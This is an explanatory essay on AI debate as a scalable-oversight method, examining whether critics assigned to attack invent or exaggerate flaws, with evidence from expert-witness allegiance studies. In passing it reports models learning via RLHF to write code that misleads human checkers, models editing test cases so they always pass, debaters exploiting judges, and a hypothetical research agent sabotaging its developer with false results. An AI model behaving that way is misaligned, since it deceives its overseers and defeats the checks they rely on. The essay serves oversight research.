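# Partisan incentives and inflated criticism in AI debate

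## How AI debate works and why the critic's side matters

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Two systems argue over an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, decides which to believe. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents the method as a way to train systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, mathematics, logic puzzles and code.

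Suppose an AI system writes a program for someone who cannot read code, and the user asks a second AI system to attack it. The second system replies that the program fails on a certain input and explains step by step how. The user now has to decide whether to run the program. A sound objection is what the user wanted, but an unsound one could lead them to discard a working program on the advice of a system that was told to find fault. The two cases look much alike to the user, since both objections are presented as a confident paragraph of technical argument.

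In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) collected transcripts from AI models working on competitive-programming problems, with a smaller model as judge. One problem asked for a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program under review rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, so with three nodes it accepted the impossible totals three and four. Judging alone, the smaller model traced the sample inputs and approved the program, which failed six of ten hidden tests. After a reviewing model pointed out the correct bound, the judge made up a new test input, traced it and rejected the program.

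In another transcript, the program was correct and passed all ten tests. The reviewing model traced it by hand, skipped the line that lowers a counter at the end of each loop, and claimed that the program gave −1 where the right answer was 3. The model defending the program pointed out the skipped line, but the reviewer repeated the faulty trace.

These reviewers were free to agree with the program, and nobody had told them to attack it. Whether telling reviewers to attack makes them invent bugs more often is a separate question, as is whether it uncovers enough real bugs to justify the invented ones. Both questions affect how a debate should be set up.

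### Why ratings stop working

Developers commonly train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the system towards outputs with high predicted ratings. This depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot, training produces systems that sound truthful but may not be.

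Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on code. In a pilot study, people checking a program typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a small code-writing model for passing the two simplest tests available. Ten students then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on inputs they chose. After training, the share of the model's programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had come to write more programs that were partly wrong and harder to read but still passed the students' tests. With only ten students and a model that is weak by present standards, the study is weak evidence for the exact numbers. The mechanism is more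 general, because training rewards any output that passes the check. Automatic checks have the same problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that AI systems in slightly misconfigured software training often edit the test cases so that they always pass.

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system that is more capable than the people evaluating it. Debate tries to solve this by adding an expert opponent that argues against the system, so the rater only has to judge whether a claimed flaw is real, rather than find it.

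### The original game

In the simplest version that Irving and colleagues describe, both systems see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues give an example of a rule for this decision: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each system trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

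The running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate stops when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The players don't list every consideration, and a player who switches to Hawaii halfway through has conceded. A debate follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, and its outcome is evidence about the whole tree only if both players chose their best move at each step.

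Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". With a single speaker, H can settle any question q for which a suitable argument x exists, so that H(q, x) = 1. This is the class NP, problems whose answers are easy to check once someone has found them. Add an opponent, and the speaker must find an argument that survives every reply y:

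∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE is thought to be far larger than NP.

The opponent covers the "for every y" in the formula. A player who tries as hard as possible to defeat x stands in for all the objections anyone might have raised, which is the theoretical case for a determined attacker. The formula also assumes that H never misjudges, so a bad objection fails and does no harm.

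Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate how many primes there are below some huge number. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If Bob disputes the total, he must say which half she miscounted. Alice then splits that half the same way, and so on, until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth from the start, Bob will lose that check whichever objections he makes.

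Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only. For real judges, their argument depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that both players will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy. They treat whether it holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

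The claim has to apply to objections as well as answers. A critic who invents a bug is lying, or at least mistaken, and the claim implies that the defender can show this to the judge. In the transcript with the missing line, the defender answered correctly, but such an answer wins only if the judge can follow it or checks the program again.

Several features of the original game affect how tempting it is to invent an objection. A player need refute only one of the opponent's arguments to win, which keeps debates short but lets a single flaw decide the result. A win-or-lose verdict also encourages a losing player to gamble, much as a Go player who is behind starts a risky fight. Irving and colleagues note that the gamble may be a search for a subtle, neglected point, which is useful, or a misleading statement. They also expect play that falls short of the perfect equilibrium to depend heavily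 on the judge, particularly on how much the judge values making a better argument relative to exposing flaws in the opponent's.

One obvious fix is to reward both players whenever both are honest. They reject it because nobody has an enforceable definition of honesty, and two players with a shared interest could agree on consistent lies.

### Who chooses the side

In many debate experiments, two players each argue for one of two opposing answers. Elasky and colleagues instead have a proposer give and defend an answer while a critic examines it for flaws. The critic may have an assigned side, which it must argue whatever it believes, or a chosen stance, which it picks after looking at the question. A critic that chooses its stance may agree with the proposer.

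The 2018 proposal lets the players choose which side to defend. Irving and colleagues contrast this with legal argument and competitive debating, and count it as a safety advantage that the game has no adversary rewarded for fooling the judge. Their experiment, however, assigned sides. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, and one had to defend a false label. Each revealed one pixel at a time to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. They assigned sides to test whether the honest player beats every liar, which would make honesty the winning strategy. This is a good way to test the game, but that doesn't make it a good way to run it.

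Many later experiments kept the assigned sides. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared such debates with "open debate", in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other automatically gets the opposite one. The first debater preferred the right one of two answers in 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without a text and 71% of questions with images, so its opponent had to argue for the wrong answer equally often. The more often the proposer is right, the more often an assigned critic has to attack a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues instead let the critic agree or disagree, but a critic who may agree can also accept a wrong answer.

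Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and no opponent replies. In Michael and colleagues' original version, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, as a worst-case model of training on human ratings. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This comparison is fairer, because requiring the consultant to defend wrong answers half the time makes its advice look worse.

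Courts have long had to choose between similar arrangements. Under adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, while under inquisitorial procedure, the judge or a neutral investigator controls the gathering. A critic assigned a side resembles a party's advocate, and one that chooses its stance is closer to the neutral investigator. Irving and colleagues thought that a better understanding of when legal argument does and doesn't reach the truth would help in designing debates between machines.

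### What the verdict decides

A verdict can serve as a reward in training or as a check on a single output. The original proposal uses it in training, so that once the systems have learned from many judged debates, the developer can ask for an answer without holding a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite two projects from 2026 that trained models by debate. One reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The other raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, though its debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

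*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. Adding a critic turns the consultancy into a debate.

Which mistakes do the most harm depends on whether debate is used for a single check or for training. In a single check, a false alarm, or an objection to something sound, means losing a good program or spending time re-examining it. A miss, a real flaw that the critic doesn't report or the judge doesn't accept, lets a bad program run. For training, Elasky and colleagues consider it worse to approve a wrong answer than to reject a right one, because approval teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejection only withholds a reward. This reasoning is fair for the proposer, but in a zero-sum game that also trains the critic, a successful false alarm rewards the critic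 for inventing a flaw and makes it more likely to do so again after the next round of training.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly how much may depend on these verdicts. It was written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The paper sketches one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps twelve hours at a time, and returns something like a research paper before the developers reset the machines.

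The argument has four main claims:

- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means giving correct answers, apart from a small fraction of errors.
- Continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is in use.
- The setting is one in which so few errors cannot add up to a disaster.

Debate verdicts supply the reward for both the training and the continued training, in which every answer and action is debated. Finally, a checking version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it is judged true in every debate.

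That last rule is strict about misses and unforgiving of false alarms. If each debate wrongly condemned a sound paper one time in twenty, and the errors were independent, ten debates would let through only about 60% of sound papers. (The figures are illustrative; Buhl and colleagues do not fix the number of debates.)

They say that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they list the quality of the human judgements among the hardest parts. They reason that judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones will not. If critics overstate flaws because their side requires it, and judges tend to believe them, the resulting errors will all be in the same direction.

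## What counts as inflated criticism

Criticism is inflated when the critic claims more flaws, or more serious ones, than their evidence supports. It doesn't matter whether the critic or the judge believes the claim. Some misleading objections aren't inflated in this sense, and they call for different remedies.

### Four kinds of misleading objection

A critic invents a flaw when it reports one without evidence, for example by claiming that a program crashes on an empty list without having run or traced it on one. The criticism is inflated even if the program does crash there. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, used to receive many made-up security reports written with AI. LWN, a news site about free software, reported that in January 2026 the project ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding security flaws, because it received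 too many worthless reports. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, wrote later that year in *ignore the slop* that such reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

A critic can also exaggerate a real flaw. In *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), Stenberg describes a bug in the curl option that sets how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed transfer. curl multiplied the number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and a large enough number overflowed, so curl retried much too early. On a 64-bit machine, the overflow required a delay setting of more than 500 million years, though on Windows 25 days was enough. Stenberg fixed it in 2019 as an ordinary bug. Four years later, the US National Vulnerability Database listed it as a security flaw and rated it 9.8 out of 10. It is hard to see what evidence could support that score, although severity is partly a matter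 of opinion and the organisation that numbers such flaws refused Stenberg's request to withdraw the entry.

This kind of inflation seems to have outlasted the made-up reports. When an AI scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, the maintainers confirmed five, as Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). They classed 36 of the rest as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all and one as completely wrong. Nine in ten of the rejected reports therefore concerned something real. (The maintainers were judging criticism of their own code, so they had a side too.)

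True statements can mislead as well. Suppose a critic says that a program takes forty seconds to sort ten million numbers, but leaves out that the task allows at most ten thousand. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) calls a statement like this true but not the whole truth. Under Sobel's definitions, speakers lie when they say something they believe is false, and deceive when they leave the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. The critic here deceives without lying, and the criticism becomes inflated only if the critic goes on to conclude that the program is too slow. The defender's job is also easier in this case, because the defender has nothing to refute and only needs to mention the limit.

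Finally, a critic may simply be wrong. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system that works on open mathematical problems and includes a critic to check its proofs. On one problem the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although human referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. On another it accepted a proof that the referees rejected. One would expect a good-faith critic with no side to defend to make errors in both directions.

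A single wrong objection rarely shows whether it came from limited ability or from inflation. The reviewer that skipped a line while tracing a correct program may have misread the code, or may have stopped checking once it had something to report. A better test is to compare how often the same critic makes such mistakes with and without a side to argue. If the rate is the same, the mistakes reflect its ability. Any extra mistakes that appear when it has a side, and that favour that side, are inflation.

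### Hard cases

Sincerity is a poor defence against the charge of inflating criticism, because arguing for a side can change what the speaker believes. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers randomly assigned sides and gave debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, debaters thought a factual statement more likely to be true if it helped their side, even though the researchers paid them for accuracy. They also thought their side had the stronger case. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not noticeably shrink them, and increasing the payment tenfold made no significant difference. The effects arose partly because debaters had spent their preparation collecting arguments for one side and failed to allow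 for that.

A debater in this position sincerely asserts the convenient fact. But the coin toss that chose the side gave no evidence about the fact, so the added confidence goes beyond the evidence and counts as inflation under the definition.

Another puzzling case is a critic that reports every doubt but labels each one unlikely. Suppose it lists twenty doubts about a program and gives each a 2% chance of being a real bug. Its criticism isn't inflated as long as about one in fifty such doubts turns out to be real. The list is still informative, because if the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one is real is about 33%. A judge would be wrong to reject the program just because there are twenty objections, or to dismiss them all because each is unlikely.

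In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code and found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more real ones. The researchers had reviewers rate hallucinated bugs and nitpicks separately from whether the critique covered the serious problems, because a critique can do well on one and badly on the other. A long list takes the judge more time to read, but it isn't inflated if the critic accurately labels how likely each objection is to be right. If the critic writes "unlikely" beside everything, including bugs it is sure of, the labels become useless and the judge can only count objections.

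A claim can be inflated even when everyone expects the exaggeration. If a lawyer always asks for twice the damages that the evidence supports, a court that halves the claim arrives at the right figure. Sobel makes the general point that lies the listener fully anticipates need not prevent the exchange of information. But the court has to know how much the lawyer exaggerates, and lawyers don't all exaggerate equally.

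Correcting for exaggeration is also harder at the top of the scale. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a speaker who bears some cost for misrepresenting the facts. The speaker almost always claims more than the truth, and claims bunch together at the top. Suppose every critic adds three points on a ten-point severity scale. A judge can subtract three from a reported 8, but a reported 10 could mean anything from 7 to 10. According to LWN, Stenberg told an audience that people hoping for a bounty label every report critical. If every report has that label, it can't help anyone decide which to read first.

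### Threshold and discernment

A critic may raise more false alarms because it has become worse at telling sound answers from flawed ones, or because it now objects on less evidence. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by modeling the critic as giving every answer a suspicion score and objecting whenever the score passes a threshold. Flawed answers score higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlap. Discernment, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores in units of their spread. The threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages.

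*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. H is the share of flawed answers that draw an objection, F is the share of sound answers that do, and z turns a share into a position on the bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means that the critic objects readily.

McAleese and colleagues' work contains clear examples of both a change of threshold and a gain in discernment. They could shift their critic's threshold by adjusting how much it was rewarded for raising additional points. A larger reward led it to miss fewer bugs but report more spurious ones. Discernment improved when people edited the critic's output, because the resulting critiques achieved a better trade-off between missed and spurious bugs than the model could alone.

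A threshold can also move without anyone intending it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and varied how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its own checking. When the reviews didn't indicate which restaurant they were about, the models rejected 39% of sound recommendations that came with no account of checking and 60% of those that came with a detailed one. They caught at least 99% of the errors either way. The threshold moved while the estimate of d′ hardly changed, which suggests that accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the models became stricter, not because their judgement got worse. However, d′ is hard to estimate when a model catches nearly every error, and the shift was much smaller in two of the five models.

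*Represented but misread* (2026) studies prompts meant to make models readier to give one answer than another. The threshold shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, while discernment shifted reliably in three of them. An instruction to attack might therefore act mostly on the threshold. But assigning the critic a side may also make it search harder, which would improve discernment, or persuade itself, which would worsen it.

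### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed. A neutral critic catches 70% of the flaws and objects to 5% of the sound answers. A partisan critic with the same discernment catches 95% of the flaws and objects to 30% of the sound answers. A third critic, who is neutral but less discerning, catches 70% of the flaws and objects to 30% of the sound answers.

| | Neutral | Partisan | Less discerning |
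|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 70 | 95 | 70 |
| Misses | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 45 | 270 | 270 |
| Chance that an objection is right | 61% | 26% | 21% |
| Likelihood ratio of an objection | 14 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Discernment (d′) | 2.17 | 2.17 | 1.05 |
| Threshold (c) | +0.56 | −0.56 | 0 |

The likelihood ratio, H divided by F, is how many times more likely an objection is when the answer is flawed than when it is sound. Before anyone objects, the odds that an answer is flawed are 1 to 9. An objection from the neutral critic multiplies those odds by 14, giving 14 to 9, or a 61% chance that the answer is flawed. An objection from the partisan critic multiplies them by about 3.2, giving a 26% chance. Most of the partisan critic's objections are therefore wrong, even though it can tell flawed answers from sound ones just as well as the neutral critic.

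In return, the partisan critic misses 5 flawed answers instead of 30, so its silence is better evidence that an answer is sound. Fewer than 1% of the answers it lets pass are flawed, compared with 3.4% for the neutral critic. The less discerning critic raises as many false alarms as the partisan one without catching more flaws, so the number of false alarms alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

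Much of the damage comes from flaws being rare. If half the answers were flawed and the likelihood ratios stayed the same, 93% of the neutral critic's objections would be right, compared with 76% of the partisan critic's. False alarm rates also vary in practice. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that usually less than 10% of the flags AI reviewers raised on clean papers were clearly false, while *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently called correct code defective.

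Disagreement between critics is weak evidence of partisanship. Two neutral critics with the rates above would disagree about roughly 128 of the 1,000 answers if their errors were independent. In *When Forensic Examiners Disagree*, Mossman (2013) used simulations and published data to study disagreement among experts who assess whether defendants are fit to stand trial. Mossman similarly found that imperfect accuracy alone could often explain much of the disagreement, even where the experts also had different thresholds.

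If the threshold drops all the way, the critic objects to all 1,000 answers. It catches every flaw, but only 10% of its objections are right, which matches the flaw rate the judge already knew. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1. Game theorists call this kind of outcome a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker sends the same message whatever the facts and the listener's decision doesn't depend on it.

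A critic assigned to attack must object whether or not the answer is wrong, so the judge learns nothing from the mere fact of an objection. The judge can learn only from its content, for instance by running the input on which the program supposedly fails or by seeing how well the objection holds up against the defender's reply. The partisan critic in the table is less constrained, since it can let answers pass and does so for 635 of them.

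### The case against partisan critics

The argument for changing how debates treat their critics has four steps:

1. Assigning a side inflates criticism.
2. Neither the judge nor the opponent fully corrects the inflation.
3. The harm exceeds the value of the extra flaws found.
4. So protocols should weaken or offset partisanship.

Researchers could test whether assigning a side inflates criticism by having one critic review the same answers twice, once with orders to attack them and once free to agree. They would need to examine what the objections claim about answers known to be sound. Counting the objections would not be enough, since a critic ordered to attack has to object. If the critic invented details no more often under those orders, and didn't describe flaws as more severe or express more confidence, then the premise that assigning a side inflates criticism would be false.

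The free critic may also be a bad baseline. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 14 models on questions with defects such as contradictory text or a missing image. On average, the models pointed out the defect in only a third of cases, and reasoning models often noticed it in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. Telling such a model to attack might only raise its criticism to the level its evidence already supported.

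A judge who knows the partisan critic's record can only partly correct for inflation. The judge can accurately treat each objection as 26% likely to be right, but still won't know which objections to believe. If the judge can't check them and considers misses and false alarms equally bad, the best policy is to ignore the partisan critic and approve everything, which lets through 100 flawed answers. Following the neutral critic would produce 75 errors (30 misses and 45 false alarms).

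To correct fully for inflated criticism, the judge would have to sort true objections from false ones with the opponent's help. The second premise fails if judges who hear partisan critics catch at least as many flaws as judges who hear neutral critics, and reject no more sound answers. Rejecting no more sound answers isn't enough, because a judge who ignores all critics would also meet that condition. Elasky and colleagues found that judges benefited from a critic when they treated its speeches as claims to verify. In two of their five pairings of models, judges verified much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its disagreement instead. The word "fully" makes this premise easy to satisfy, so the size of the remaining error matters more than whether any remains.

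The third premise concerns how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. In the illustration, the partisan critic makes 25 extra catches but raises 225 extra false alarms, or nine per extra catch. If the judge accepts every objection, the trade is worthwhile only when a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Chen and colleagues calculated a break-even ratio of about fifteen for the shift they measured, with half the recommendations flawed. Quick checking would undermine the premise, because where a judge can dismiss an objection by running one test, 270 false alarms may take only a few minutes to clear.

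It would also fail if partisans found flaws that neutral critics miss at any threshold. The right comparison is with a neutral critic told to report every doubt, since a lower threshold will produce extra catches even when no one is assigned a side. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that comparing two AI judges at their default thresholds can rank the strictly worse one higher. It proposes asking each judge for a graded verdict and applying the threshold afterwards, which would work equally well for critics.

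A partisan critic would also have to improve on a critic that is free to agree, not just on having no critic. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree, and in the three pairings where debate helped, they cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which judges rejected right answers stayed roughly the same.

The recommendation depends on a remedy that works, and the premises don't show that one exists. A protocol can weaken partisanship by letting the critic choose its stance, or offset it by keeping assigned sides and penalising objections that fail. But a critic allowed to agree might do so too readily, and one facing penalties might withhold a well-founded doubt. If trials showed that every such change let through flaws that did more harm than the false alarms it prevented, the recommendation would be wrong even if assigned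 sides do inflate criticism.

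## Do expert witnesses lean towards the side that hired them?

To test whether having a side inflates criticism, researchers can give comparable critics the same material, tell them they are working for different sides, and compare their reports. Psychologists have done this with expert witnesses. In adversarial court proceedings, each party usually finds and pays its own experts, although their professional codes require them to be objective. Adversarial allegiance is the tendency of experts' opinions to lean towards the side that hired them.

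Most of the research concerns American trials under sexually violent predator laws, which allow a state to confine a sex offender indefinitely after he has served his sentence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* recounts the case of Leroy Hendricks, the first man Kansas confined under its law, who was close to release when the state sought to keep him confined based on an expert's opinion. These trials often depend on the testimony of two psychologists, one for the state and one for the offender, who work from much the same file. The two usually score the offender on the same standard instruments, so researchers can measure their disagreement in points.

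### An experiment with a false client

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) lists 20 traits. The evaluator scores each one 0 if it is absent, 1 if it may be present and 2 if it definitely is, for a total of up to 40. Evaluators often classify people who score 30 or more as psychopaths. Some items, such as juvenile delinquency, are matters of record, but others, such as superficial charm or lack of remorse, depend on the evaluator's impression. A second instrument, the Static-99R, estimates how likely a convicted sex offender is to offend again. It has a maximum score of 12 and leaves the evaluator much less to decide, because its ten items are mostly facts such as his age and earlier convictions.

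In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on both instruments. They recruited the experts by offering free training to those who would return a few weeks later to score case files for an out-of-state agency, at $100 a file. When the experts returned, each spent 15 minutes with a retired lawyer, who told a randomly chosen half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. The agency and the trial were fictitious. Everyone scored the same three files from old cases, and some also scored a fourth, about a man with very few psychopathic traits.

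The lawyer's talk was mild. According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a blog post about the study, he said as a defence lawyer that "not every sex offender really poses a high risk of reoffending". As a prosecutor, he said that the men his office brought to trial were a select group and more likely than others to reoffend. In both roles he hinted at more work if the consultation went well. Four participants realised they were being deceived, and the researchers discarded their scores.

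Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same men higher scores. Pacific Standard and *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* between them give these details:

| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the sides | About 3 points on each of the three main cases | Smaller, and statistically significant in one case of four |
| Opposing pairs in which the prosecution's expert scored higher by more than two standard errors | 29% | 18–20% |

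The fourth man's PCL-R scores were so low that the defence's experts had little room to go lower.

Murrie and colleagues report effects of up to d = 0.85. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' average scores, here those of prosecution and defence experts, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. (The d′ used to compare sound and flawed answers has the same form.) If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that the average prosecution expert scores a man higher than about 80% of defence experts do, and that if a court picked one expert from each side at random, the defence's expert would still give the higher score about 27% of the time.

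The standard error in the table is the typical gap between a score and the one a perfect measurement would give, about three points on the PCL-R. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that chance alone should put the prosecution expert's score more than six points higher in fewer than 3% of pairs. That figure looks too low, because both scores contain errors, so the difference between them varies more than either does. Allowing for this raises the chance figure to about 8%, still far below 29%.

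Experts on the same side also disagreed widely. The prosecution's experts scored one man from about 12 to 35 on the PCL-R, and the defence's experts scored him from about 17 to 34. Because scores vary this much, a three-point lean that is easy to see in the average of fifty experts is almost impossible to see in one expert's report.

Each expert scored the files for one side only, so nobody can say how any of them would have scored for the other side, or how many stayed neutral. UVA Health, part of the university where Murrie works, said that not every expert showed biased scoring. But the three-point gap would look the same if every expert had moved by a point and a half, or if half had moved by three points and the rest not at all. The researchers did establish that a handful of extreme scorers had not produced the gap. They also tested whether experience, specialty or attitude to sex offenders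 made an expert more likely to lean, and found that none did.

The investigators' project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes follow-up surveys in which all the experts agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought themselves relatively free of it. Those in the public sector thought private practitioners were most at risk, and older experts suspected younger ones. An expert's sincere assurance of neutrality is therefore weak evidence that the expert is neutral.

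The prosecutor's remark could justify expecting a higher risk, if his office really does select the most dangerous men, but it is no reason to find a man in a file more glib. Yet the gap was larger on the PCL-R, where impressions matter. A more serious limitation is that no group worked for a neutral client. Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, the gap can't reflect the evidence, so at least one side must have departed from it, but the experiment doesn't show which.

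The researchers argue that experts in real cases lean more towards the side that hired them, since they may work with a lawyer for months and can choose which records to look for and what to ask the offender. That seems likely, although real experts also expect cross-examination, which might restrain them. The participants in this experiment had no reason to expect it.

### Experts who choose, and lawyers who choose them

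Members of the same team had earlier reviewed the records of all 43 such trials in Texas from 2000 onwards. In 23 of them, experts for both sides reported a PCL-R score. The state's experts gave an average score of 25.9 and the defence's 18.0, a gap of nearly eight points (d = 1.03). In 14 of the 23 cases, the state's expert scored the man more than six points higher than the defence's expert did, while the defence's expert never scored him higher by that much. State experts gave nine men a score of 30 or more, and the defence's expert did the same for one of them.

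The intraclass correlation between the experts' scores, which is roughly the share of the variation that comes from real differences between offenders, was 0.39. The PCL-R manual reports 0.86 for male prisoners. Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues (2012) recall in *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct* that a larger study in 2009 again found state experts giving higher scores, with a d above 0.83. In their own sample, agreement between opposing experts was between 0.43 and 0.52.

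The scores of opposing experts point to allegiance because they differ in a consistent direction. Low agreement alone would not be evidence of it, because PCL-R scores in these trials are unreliable even when both experts work for the same side. Boccaccini and colleagues also looked at 32 offenders whom two state experts had scored, and those experts agreed no better, at 0.40.

Experts' scores can consistently favour the side that hired them even when no expert is biased, because lawyers choose which experts to call. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, distinguish allegiance effects, in which an expert's opinion shifts after the expert is hired, from selection effects, in which lawyers pick experts who already favour their side. Suppose that honest experts' scores for the same man vary by chance with a standard deviation of five points.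 If a defence lawyer consults three of them and calls the one with the lowest score, that score will be about four points too low on average, which would account for half the gap in Texas.

The Texas records can't rule this out, because courts never hear from the experts lawyers consult and then drop. Defence lawyers there often asked more than one evaluator for a preliminary opinion. In 19 trials, the state's expert gave a PCL-R score and the defence's expert didn't, perhaps because the defence's expert agreed with the state's score or because giving one would have hurt the case. When the researchers assumed perfect agreement in all 19, the average gap fell to 4.3 points, which was still larger than chance would explain. Most of the state's experts had scored the men during routine screening, before anyone decided to hold a trial, so they weren't partisans in the full sense.

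The 2013 experiment assigned experts to sides at random, so selection can't explain the gap it found. That gap was about three points, well under half of the Texas figure. The rest of the Texas gap could come from selection, longer contact with lawyers, different interviews with the offender, or all of these.

Experts can also choose which side they work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in jurisdictions with the death penalty which clients they would accept in a capital case. Most of them (140) would accept any of the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 42 would refuse all such work, and six would work only for the court. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution (some of them would also work for the court), and none would do the reverse.

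Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the rest. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher scores mean greater support, they averaged 2.0, while those who would work for anyone averaged 3.3. Each extra point more than tripled the odds that a psychologist would accept any client rather than refuse only the prosecution. So some experts on the defence side already hold a view that suits it before they are hired, and the client's influence would add to that.

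However, the survey doesn't show that those views change anyone's findings. Neal asked whether experts would take cases and did not collect their opinions on any defendant. Capital punishment is also an unusually strong test, since few experts are likely to feel as deeply about building defects or accounting standards. Even in capital cases, two-thirds of the sample would work for any side.

A related survey suggests that partisanship can appear after scoring. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* presents work by Chevalier and colleagues, who asked 109 evaluators how they report the Static-99R. To translate a score into a chance of reoffending, an evaluator can choose among several comparison groups with different reoffending rates. Evaluators who usually worked for the defence were more likely to choose ways of reporting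 that conveyed the lowest possible risk. Two experts could agree on every item and still give a court different impressions, without either making a false statement. The evaluators had chosen or drifted into their usual side, so this survey can't separate selection from allegiance either.

### Which side was wrong

Critics who lean towards one side are a problem for a judge mainly if they lean away from the truth. In a predator trial the state's expert makes the accusation, so inflated criticism might show up as state scores that are too high. For *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) had two independent raters rescore 88 offenders from their files. Half of the offenders already had scores from both sides, and the other half had a score only from the state.

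The independent raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, at 0.95. In the cases with opposing experts, the raters' agreement was 0.29 with the state's experts and 0.14 with the defence's. Surprisingly, the raters scored the offenders higher than the experts had. If the raters were right, the state's experts were too lenient on average, and the defence's experts, who gave even lower scores, were further off. The partisanship in these trials would then have consisted more of hiding flaws than of inventing them.

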